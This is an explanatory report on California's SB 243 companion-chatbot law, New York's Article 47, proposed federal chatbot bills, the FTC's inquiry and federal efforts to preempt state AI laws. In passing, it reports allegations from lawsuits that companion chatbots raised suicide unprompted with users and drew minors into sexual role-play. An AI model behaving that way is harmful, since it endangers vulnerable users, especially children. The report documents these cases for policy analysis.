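# Steve Padilla's SB 243, companion chatbot rules in the United States, and federal efforts to override state AI laws

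## What does SB 243 require, and how does it differ from New York's law?

SB 243 is a California law on companion chatbots, AI systems that many people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that offer these products in California must keep a procedure for conversations about suicide, take further steps with children and, under certain conditions, tell users that they are talking to software. New York enacted a shorter law on the same products, Article 47 of its General Business Law, five months before Newsom signed SB 243. Both laws are now part of a larger dispute over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI.

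Steve Padilla, the Democrat who wrote SB 243, is a former mayor of Chula Vista. He won his seat in the California State Senate in 2022 and represents a district running from San Diego to the Coachella Valley. Alex Padilla, who has also spoken on the federal measures, is a different person and a US senator from California.

Four terms recur in the dispute. Under SB 243, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. The operator is the person or company that makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, so the duties fall on whoever offers the service, even if another firm built the underlying model. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a law without waiting for a public official to enforce it. Preemption occurs when valid federal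 law displaces state law on the same matter. If federal law preempted SB 243, Californians could lose the protections in the enacted law, which offers less than its early drafts did.

### The California law, section by section

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) turns on what a system can do, whatever its maker had in mind. Three kinds of product fall outside it:

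- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor generate responses likely to stir a user's emotions.

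Each exclusion has a condition. A game character that will talk with a player about depression loses the exemption. The word "only" in the business exclusion makes it hard for a general assistant to qualify, since people use such assistants for both work and companionship. CalMatters (2025) gave ChatGPT as an example of a product the law covers.

Section 22602 sets out the main duties. If a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. This test is objective, so a service that labels its characters as artificial on every page can fairly argue that it owes adults no notice. The section also does not set an interval for repeating the notice to adults.

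The suicide provision protects users of every age. To let a chatbot engage with users, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis line when a user expresses such thoughts, and the operator must publish its details online. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself after forming an attachment to a chatbot, testified for the bill. In the California State Senate's press release on the signing, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, she said that a chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child or vulnerable person about suicide. The statute requires less than that, because it sets no standard for how well the protocol must work and does not require an agency to approve it.

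The operator has three further duties toward users it knows are minors. It must disclose that they are interacting with AI. By default, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing interaction to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. This last duty does not clearly cover written sexual role-play, which figured in the lawsuit over Setzer's death. Adam's Law, a 2026 statute that Padilla also wrote, replaces these three duties.

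Every operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. The reports must give the number of crisis referrals in the preceding year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting suicidal ideation and preventing chatbot responses about it. They must not contain personal information.

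SB 243 is enforced through private lawsuits. A person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation may sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Injury in fact means, roughly, a real harm to the person suing, so a violation alone is not enough. The chapter gives the attorney general no enforcement role, although it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. Under its severability clause, if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive.

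### What the legislature took out

When Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, it was aimed at chatbots used by minors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*. It would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique familiar from gambling and social media. By late March the bill covered all users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes that version, which would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, remind every user at the start and every three hours that the chatbot was not human, and submit to regular third-party audits. Operators would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often a chatbot brought up the subject.

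The final law lacks nearly all of this. It keeps the three-hour reminder only for known minors. The ban on manipulative rewards was gone by September. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) had interpreted that ban as covering unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". Amendments of September 4 removed the audits and added the exclusions for games and speakers. The change to the reports may matter most to researchers, because a count of referrals shows how often a safety message appeared on screen but not how often a chatbot raised suicide unprompted, the failure that the lawsuits allege.

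SB 243 passed by wide margins both before and after it was amended. The Senate passed the stronger, earlier version 28 to 5 in June. The Assembly passed the amended version 59 to 1 on September 10, with 20 members absent or not voting, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 33 to 3 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025).

TechNet, a trade association, had opposed the bill on behalf of a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The coalition argued that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose models, and it asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a "social need". It also objected to the cost of audits and reports, and warned that duties toward minors would force companies to verify every user's age. It wanted only the attorney general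 to enforce the law, because private suits could punish a company for a glitch that delayed one three-hour notice.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the wide definition. In its analysis, the committee noted that people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots, citing a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT, but that a mock interview is hardly a core social relationship. The committee's position seems right as policy, though it leaves courts to decide how to distinguish companionship from assistance. The legislature largely addressed the coalition's objection about age by limiting the duties concerning minors to users an operator "knows" to be minors. A user whose reminder came late must still show that the delay caused an injury, which weakens the complaint about glitches.

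The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, argued that the rewards ban, the suicide protocol and the warning about minors would all fail strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. That test normally applies to laws that regulate speech because of its content, and it requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for the final vote, still included the objection to the rewards ban, although the ban was no longer in the bill. The other two objections apply to the law as enacted. The warning is probably safer from challenge than the protocol, because courts review compelled disclosures in commerce more leniently. The protocol is more open to challenge because the foundation called it vague and its final wording covers what the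 chatbot produces, while the earlier wording concerned a response to what the user had said.

Several of Padilla's allies also withdrew their support because of the late amendments. In *SB 243 Remove Support*, a letter dated September 7, Haworth (2025) withdrew the backing of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, over the weaker notices and protections for minors, the exemptions for games and smart speakers, the loss of audits, and the wait until July 2027 for reports. Haworth argued that operators can easily ignore a rule that depends on actual knowledge of a child's age. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that Common Sense Media, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and Mothers Against Media Addiction had also dropped their support. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight shifted their support to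 a stricter children's bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

The trade group CCIA, by contrast, ended up supporting SB 243, CalMatters reported, although the Senate's list of opponents, verified on September 10, still included it. TechNet kept its reservations. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the recent amendments had been worked out with Newsom's office. Padilla confirmed that he was working with the governor's staff and defended the compromise by saying that a bill protects nobody until the governor signs it. His argument has some weight, given that Newsom vetoed AB 1064, but it doesn't address the pediatricians' worry that a weak law could lead parents to believe their children are safer than they are.

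### New York's Article 47

New York's rules drew far less attention because the legislature passed them as part of the state budget. They came from bills that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez had sponsored (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*).

New York's law is narrower in scope than California's. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing all of three things: remembering earlier sessions and preferences to personalize the exchange, asking unprompted emotion-based questions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their private lives, but asks how they feel only when the conversation calls for it, could be covered by SB 243 but not by New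 York's Article 47. New York also exempts systems "primarily" designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California exempts only those with no other use, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant has a much better case for exemption in New York.

For the products it covers, however, Article 47 requires more notice to adults than SB 243 does. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice telling users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. It is required even if no one would be fooled. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a notice that must also state that the program cannot feel human emotion, but the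 enacted text does not require this.

The two laws' crisis rules overlap heavily. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from operating or providing an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including a referral to a service such as the 988 hotline. California's law also covers what the chatbot generates, and it requires operators to publish their protocols and, from 2027, to report on them. New York's Article 47 doesn't require publication or reporting, and it has no counterpart to California's rules on breaks and sexual content for minors.

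The two states differ most on enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) allows the attorney general to seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for a violation, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was hurt, and users have no right to sue under the law.

Padilla's office called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation. The dates do not support the claim:

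| | Article 47 (New York) | SB 243 (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | May 9, 2025 | October 13, 2025 |
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

New York enacted its law 157 days before California enacted SB 243, based on the New York date in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), and the law took effect 57 days before SB 243 did. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Passes Novel Law Requiring Safeguards for AI Companions* had already described New York as the first state to require such safeguards, and noted that Utah had passed disclosure rules for mental health chatbots in March 2025. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that, before SB 243 took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul was reminding companies that New York's law was in effect. Unlike New York's Article 47, SB 243 gives injured users a right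 to sue and sets separate duties toward minors.

In October 2026 Hochul signed another New York law, which prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion chatbot features for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. The state attorney general will enforce it, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Providers will have to check users' ages by more than one method, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

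### A worked example

A hypothetical case can be used to compare SB 243 and New York's Article 47 as they stood in early 2026. A 15-year-old and an adult each chat for four unbroken hours a day, for ten days, on a platform that meets both states' definitions. The operator knows the teenager's age, gives every opening notice and keeps a proper crisis protocol, but omits every periodic reminder. The comparison applies SB 243 as if both users lived in California, and Article 47 as if they lived in New York.

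| | SB 243 | Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders missed, 15-year-old | 10 | 10 |
| Reminders missed, adult | 0 (none required) | 10 |
| Who can act | The 15-year-old, if injured | The attorney general |
| Possible sum | $1,000 or $10,000, or actual damages if greater | Up to $150,000 |
| Who receives it | The 15-year-old | Suicide prevention fund |

Each four-hour session passes the three-hour mark once, so the operator misses one reminder per day. The adult has no claim in California because the law doesn't require periodic reminders for adults. The teenager has a claim only with proof of an injury caused by the missing reminders. That may be hard to prove, since a lawyer would have to link them to harm such as lost sleep or worsening depression. If the operator hadn't known the teenager was a minor, the teenager would have no claim in California, but New York's rule would still apply.

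The sum in California depends on what counts as one violation, which SB 243 does not specify. If each of the ten missed reminders is a violation, the statutory amount is $10,000. If the ten-day failure is a single violation, it is $1,000. The teenager recovers the statutory amount or the actual loss, whichever is greater. If the family can prove that the omission caused $4,000 in counseling costs, the teenager would therefore recover $10,000 under the first reading and $4,000 under the second, plus attorney's fees in either case.

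New York's figure is $150,000, which is ten days at the $15,000 maximum, but a court could set it far lower. Article 47 is also ambiguous about whether failures toward two users on the same day count as one violation or two. If they count as two, the maximum doubles to $300,000.

With only two users, New York's law looks far more costly to the operator, but with many users, California's could cost more. If an operator missed ten reminders for each of 1,000 known minors in California, and each minor proved an injury, statutory damages could reach $10 million under the method of counting violations most favorable to the minors. If New York imposed a single penalty per day, the total for the ten days would still be at most $150,000.

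## What have the Federal Trade Commission and Congress done about companion chatbots?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied companion chatbots, and Congress has debated rules for them but does not appear to have enacted any as of early December 2026. The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened its study on September 11, 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 243. Since then, the House has passed a package that covers chatbots, and Senate committees have approved several other bills. The two most developed proposals, the GUARD Act and the SAFE BOTs Act, differ on whether children may use companion chatbots. Neither would give families a new right to sue, and both would leave stricter state laws in force.

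### The FTC's 6(b) inquiry

The FTC voted 3-0 to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions for a study, using its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how companion bots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

The questions go much further than the annual reports that SB 243 requires. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the model for the orders, gave each company 45 days to respond and required an official to swear to the answers. Most of the questions reach back to January 2022. They cover four main subjects:

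- **Children.** Companies had to explain how they check ages, what they do when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child, and how often minors receive sexually themed output.
- **Engagement.** The order asked for monthly revenue and time spent on each product, broken down by age group, and for any plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent.
- **Testing.** Companies had to describe the safety measures they had considered, including those they rejected and why. They also had to produce research linking their products to harm, and documents about concerns that their own employees had raised.
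- **Data.** The order asked what personal information companies collect, what they infer from conversations, and who receives it.

The FTC asked companies for some information that California's legislature cut from SB 243's reports. It asked for the date of every output that a company had linked to a harm, the age group of the affected user, and what the company did about it. The agency may therefore hold a better record of chatbot failures than California will get from its count of crisis referrals. The public will see less of that record, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A parent probably couldn't use the final report to compare companies' products.

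The order also defines an AI companion product more broadly than SB 243 does. Its definition includes programs that simulate human-like communication by offering educational or professional advice, so it covers general-purpose assistants. TechNet's coalition objected to similar breadth in SB 243, but a broad definition burdens companies less in a questionnaire than in a statute that people can sue under.

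The inquiry requires companies to answer questions. It does not tell them how to design or sell a chatbot, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* (2025) advised companies that it imposed no new rules. An order is also not an accusation. The FTC says 6(b) studies "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose", so a final report would describe the industry without ruling that anyone had broken the law. The agency could still open a separate investigation based on what it learned. DLA Piper noted that such studies often take years to yield a public report, and the FTC appears to have published no findings from this one in its first fifteen months.

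In 2026 the FTC also began an investigation into possible breaches of consumer protection law, separate from its 6(b) inquiry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such an investigation can lead to a lawsuit or a settlement. OpenAI is subject to both proceedings, while Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 6(b) inquiry. The investigation reportedly covers much more than companionship or children.

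### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and other senators from both parties. The bill would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. The amended version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. It may show persistent affection or engage with a user's emotional disclosures, or it may keep a persistent persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

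To enforce the ban, companies would have to check the age of every companion user, including adults. On the day the law took effect, they would have to freeze all existing companion accounts and restore each one only after verifying that its owner was an adult. New users would go through the same check, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. SB 243 does not require these checks because its duties toward minors apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor.

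The bill also sets rules for chatbots in general. Every public chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human. A company could face a criminal fine of up to $250,000 per offense if it knew, or recklessly disregarded, that its chatbot engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or induced them to kill themselves. The sexual offense includes erotic description, so it could apply to written role-play, which SB 243 does not clearly cover.

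Senators narrowed the bill before the Judiciary Committee approved it. The original would have required accounts and age checks for nearly all chatbots, and reminders every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. The amended version limits age checks to companion chatbots and drops the 30-minute rule, but it raises the maximum penalties from $100,000 to $250,000. The Electronic Frontier Foundation acknowledged that the change addressed some of its broadest concerns, but it still opposes the bill because of its effects on privacy, online speech and parental choice.

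### The SAFE BOTs and AWARE Acts

The House chose to regulate children's use of chatbots rather than ban it. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, introduced the SAFE BOTs Act in December 2025, and the House later added it to a larger children's package, the KIDS Act. The House passed the package on June 29, 2026, by 267 to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The House used a fast-track procedure that required the support of two-thirds of those voting, and the package passed with 11 votes more than it needed.

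The text in the Congressional Record (2026) resembles SB 243's rules for minors. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system at the first interaction and whenever a young user asks. It would have to give crisis hotline information when the user brings up suicide, and advise a break after three hours of continuous use. It could not falsely claim to be a licensed professional. Providers would also need reasonable policies to address sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

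The SAFE BOTs Act and SB 243 only partly overlap, and each covers some cases the other misses. The SAFE BOTs Act covers consumer chatbots generally, whether or not they can sustain a relationship. Its duties apply when a provider "should have known" that a user was a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts will probably read that test as covering what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. This would help children whom SB 243 misses because it requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor. But the House bill protects only users under 17, while SB 243's suicide protocol also covers adults.

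The AWARE Act, in the same package, would give the FTC a year to publish educational material for parents, teachers and minors on the risks and benefits of chatbots, on privacy, and on how parents can support safe use. It would place no duties on chatbot companies.

| | GUARD Act | SAFE BOTs Act | AWARE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI companions; some rules for all public chatbots | Consumer chatbots, unless chat is incidental to the service | None regulated |
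| Age rule | Bars under-18s; checks every companion user's age | Protects under-17s if the provider knows or should know their age | Education about use by under-17s |
| Main duties | Age checks, ban on minors, AI disclosure | AI disclosure, crisis information, break advice, safety policies | FTC publishes guidance |
| Enforcer | US attorney general; state attorneys general for injunctions | FTC and state attorneys general | No company duties to enforce |
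| State law | Floor: keeps laws "at least as protective" | Floor: displaces only conflicting laws | Same clause as SAFE BOTs |
| Latest major step | Senate committee approval, April 30, 2026 | House passage, June 29, 2026 | House passage, June 29, 2026 |

### Other bills in the Senate

The Senate has several competing proposals. On August 5, 2026, its Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, written by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The bill would require companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents oversee their children's use and consent to a teenager's use, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Companies would also have to set protective defaults and make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide. The same day, the committee approved Senator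 Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. His office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) describes the bill as requiring safety and privacy safeguards in chatbots for minors.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced another bill, the CHAT Act, in September 2025. It would require a parent's consent before a minor uses a companion chatbot. In July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a companion chatbot bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

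Senators seem to agree broadly on the need to act, given how many bills have sponsors from both parties, but they have not settled on one approach. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must start again.

### Access for minors and lawsuits by families

SB 243 and the SAFE BOTs Act let minors use companion chatbots with safeguards, while the GUARD Act bars minors from using them. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who introduced the House version of the GUARD Act, said in a statement from her office (2026) that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots". Her bill is narrower than that and would still let them use a homework assistant that does not act as a companion.

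The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes the ban. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that a single rule for all minors ignores that 16-year-olds are more mature than 13-year-olds, and that parents should decide. This is a reasonable objection to the age limit, but parental control does little for a child whose parents don't know about the chatbot. The choice between a ban and safeguards also depends on how well age checks keep children out and how well chatbots with safeguards handle a crisis. The FTC's questions about testing and age checks could produce evidence on both, so the agency has good reason to publish its findings soon.

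SB 243 lets families sue over violations, but neither federal bill would give them that right. The GUARD Act would let the US attorney general seek up to $250,000 per violation, while state attorneys general could seek only an injunction. According to the Congressional Research Service, the KIDS Act would also let state attorneys general seek damages or restitution for residents. A family might receive money that way, but only if a public official brought the case.

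Under the GUARD Act, the operator should never have admitted the 15-year-old who missed ten break reminders, and any civil penalty would go to the government. Under the SAFE BOTs Act, the FTC or a state attorney general could act on the missing break advice. Under either bill, the family would need SB 243 or another state law to sue on its own behalf. The KIDS Act expressly preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, so families could still bring claims under those laws over a chatbot's design.

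### A national rule or a federal floor

Families could lose those rights if a federal law overrides state law. ITIF faults the GUARD Act for leaving state laws in place, because companies would still face different state rules on children's use of chatbots. The differences between California's and New York's laws partly support this complaint. The KIDS Act would not solve this problem either. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned companies not to assume it would create a single national compliance standard.

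Supporters of state authority answer that a national rule should not stop states from doing more. House Democrats made this argument in March 2026, when Republicans advanced an earlier version of the package along party lines. The Democrats said its preemption language would limit stronger state protections for children, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). The bipartisan version that passed in June would override state laws only where they conflict with it, and would preserve those that give minors greater protection.

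PYMNTS reported that a bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general warned that the House legislation could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, cited their concerns when she voted against it. The bill sets a federal floor, but courts can find a conflict even when a company is able to obey both the state and federal laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that a state law can also fail if it stands as an obstacle to the purposes of the federal one. A company could use that argument to challenge a strict state rule, though the bill's clause protecting stronger state laws for minors would make such a challenge to SB 243 hard to win.

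The GUARD Act's clause is less favorable to California. It preserves state laws "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal act, and an operator could argue that SB 243 falls outside the clause because it allows minors to use products that the act would forbid. If a court compared the laws requirement by requirement, SB 243's suicide protocol for adults should qualify, since the GUARD Act has no equivalent. SB 243 might well survive even without the clause, because an operator could comply with both laws by excluding minors and maintaining the protocol. But California would lose the option of letting teenagers use companion chatbots with safeguards, because the federal minimum would be a ban.

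The House's terms may change in the Senate. PYMNTS reported that many Senate Republicans and technology companies favor preempting state AI laws, and that negotiators expected to reopen the question there.

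## Could the federal government override SB 243?

Congress could override SB 243 by passing a law, and a federal agency could do so by regulation with authority from Congress. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have done so. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 is the best-known attempt to stop states from regulating AI, but it cannot displace a state law by itself, and the agencies carrying it out have concentrated on Colorado. The greater risk to SB 243 comes from Congress, where members have repeatedly proposed general limits on state AI laws.

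### The moratorium proposal and the defense bill

The House made the broadest attempt in May 2025, while SB 243 was still a bill. It passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, but SB 243 would not have qualified because it regulates AI specifically. A family suing under SB 243 could have argued that the clause barred only enforcement by the state, and that the law relies on private lawsuits. That argument would probably have failed because a court that awards damages is part of the state.

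The Senate's version, led by Ted Cruz, tied the ban to federal broadband money. According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts would have put broadband money at risk only for states that accepted a share of $500 million in new funding. California could have declined the new funding and kept enforcing its laws. The last revision also shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety that did not unduly burden AI. This exemption would have helped SB 243's rules for minors more than its rules for adults. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

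Supporters tried again late that year to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers left the preemption language out, and according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026), the administration then turned to executive action. A draft of the executive order had leaked in November, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state policy, suspected that the White House meant the draft as leverage over the defense bill. Whether the defense bill would have overridden SB 243 depends on the wording of the preemption language, which Congress never adopted.

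### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It gives federal agencies five main tasks, each of which could affect SB 243 differently:

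| Agency and task | Deadline | Possible effect on SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | A direct lawsuit against California |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | None by itself, but a listing could lead to a lawsuit or loss of funds |
| Commerce Department: deny certain broadband funds to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 | Financial pressure to repeal or stop enforcing it |
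| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | A possible conflict with its notices and annual reports |
| FTC: explain when federal law preempts state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | An argument against its limits on chatbot output |

The order also directs all agencies to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with a disfavored AI law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

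None of these instructions displaces SB 243 or changes the duties of chatbot operators in California. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, and regulations can too when Congress has given the agency the power to issue them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot give them a power that Congress withheld. Bullock, of the research group LawAI, notes that the order does not purport to preempt state law.

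SB 243 was still a plausible candidate for the Commerce list. The list must include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs or that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. SB 243 limits what chatbots may produce about suicide and requires notices, a published protocol and annual reports. Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it unclear whether Commerce would list SB 243 or New York's companion law.

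### How far the child-safety exception goes

The order's exception for "child safety protections" applies only to its proposal for federal legislation. Section 8(a) tells two White House advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Section 8(b) says "the legislative recommendation" must not propose preempting otherwise lawful child-safety laws. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce list and federal funding have no such exception, so the Justice Department could sue over a state child-safety law without disobeying the order.

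Bullock reports that some right-leaning commentators think agencies would leave child-safety laws alone anyway. This is plausible, since the order's opening section says a national framework should protect children, and a lawsuit to make chatbots less safe for them would be unpopular. But Bullock points out that the category is poorly defined and states could recast many laws the administration opposes as child-safety measures. It may not want to spare them all.

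Even a generous reading of the exception would not clearly cover all of SB 243. It would easily cover the duties toward known minors, whether in their original form or as Adam's Law rewrites them, and the warning that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. The notice for people who might mistake a chatbot for a human is ordinary consumer protection. The suicide protocol is harder to classify because it protects users of all ages, though much of the support for Padilla's bill came in response to the deaths of teenagers.

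If Congress enacted a preemption law with the same exception, a court could preserve SB 243's whole suicide prevention protocol because children benefit from it, preempt the whole protocol because it regulates service to adults, or preserve it for minors alone. Preserving it for minors alone would work badly. The protocol currently doesn't require operators to know a user's age, so it protects a child who has lied about being 18. If it covered only minors, operators would have to work out which users were minors, and they could miss that child. Congress could avoid the problem by naming suicide prevention in the exception.

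### How the agencies have used the order

In its main court action so far, the Justice Department moved on April 24, 2026, to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since revised. The department argued that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument would be little help against SB 243, which does not classify anyone by race or sex. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department's announcement did not mention the new task force, although the order may well have led to the case. xAI has also sued California over AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data. The federal government does not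 appear to have sued California over SB 243.

The Commerce list was due on March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), but Commerce still had not released it when Jenner & Block wrote about the April filing. The delay also affects two other measures, because the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication and the broadband penalty applies only to states with listed laws.

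The penalty applies to about $21 billion left over from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for high-speed internet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance on which states might lose money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it directed some of the money to homes and businesses without service and deferred decisions about the rest. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) cited one estimate that the new round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The new round could take up to 277 days, so NTIA may not settle the question of AI conditions until June 2027. NTIA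 does not appear to have denied California any of this money because of SB 243.

If NTIA withheld funds, California would have an arguable case because Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not clearly authorize the agency to punish states for AI laws. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the Department of Transportation's attempt to make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But Bullock warns that the broadband statute sharply limits judicial review and exempts NTIA's decisions from some of the usual rules. Even a state that eventually won could wait years for its money. California can withstand the delay better than a small rural state can, so the threat is more likely to deter new laws elsewhere than to end SB 243.

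The FCC has a weaker basis for acting because Congress gave it authority over telecommunications, and a chatbot is not a telecommunications service. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) quotes a letter in which nearly two dozen state attorneys general, two of them Republicans, warned the FCC that courts would strike down any attempt to preempt state AI laws. Any standard the FCC adopted would concern AI models, not the crisis referrals and protocols that services must report under SB 243.

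In July 2026, four months after its deadline, the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems toward ideological goals. The FTC argued that such steering could deceive consumers, and that federal law impliedly preempts a state law to the extent that the two conflict. It again used Colorado as its example. A policy statement generally cannot preempt a state law, but the FTC or a company could cite it in court.

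Suppose a user asks a companion chatbot to help write a suicide note, and the chatbot refuses and gives a crisis line number. By following SB 243's protocol, the operator has steered the output away from what the user wanted. On the FTC's theory, that could be deceptive if the operator hid its purpose. But SB 243 requires the operator to publish the protocol. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a disclosure buried in the terms of service might not satisfy the FTC, so a careful operator would also explain the protocol inside the product. The operator could then comply with both SB 243 and the FTC's policy. SB 243's other main notice, that the chatbot is not human, prevents deception.

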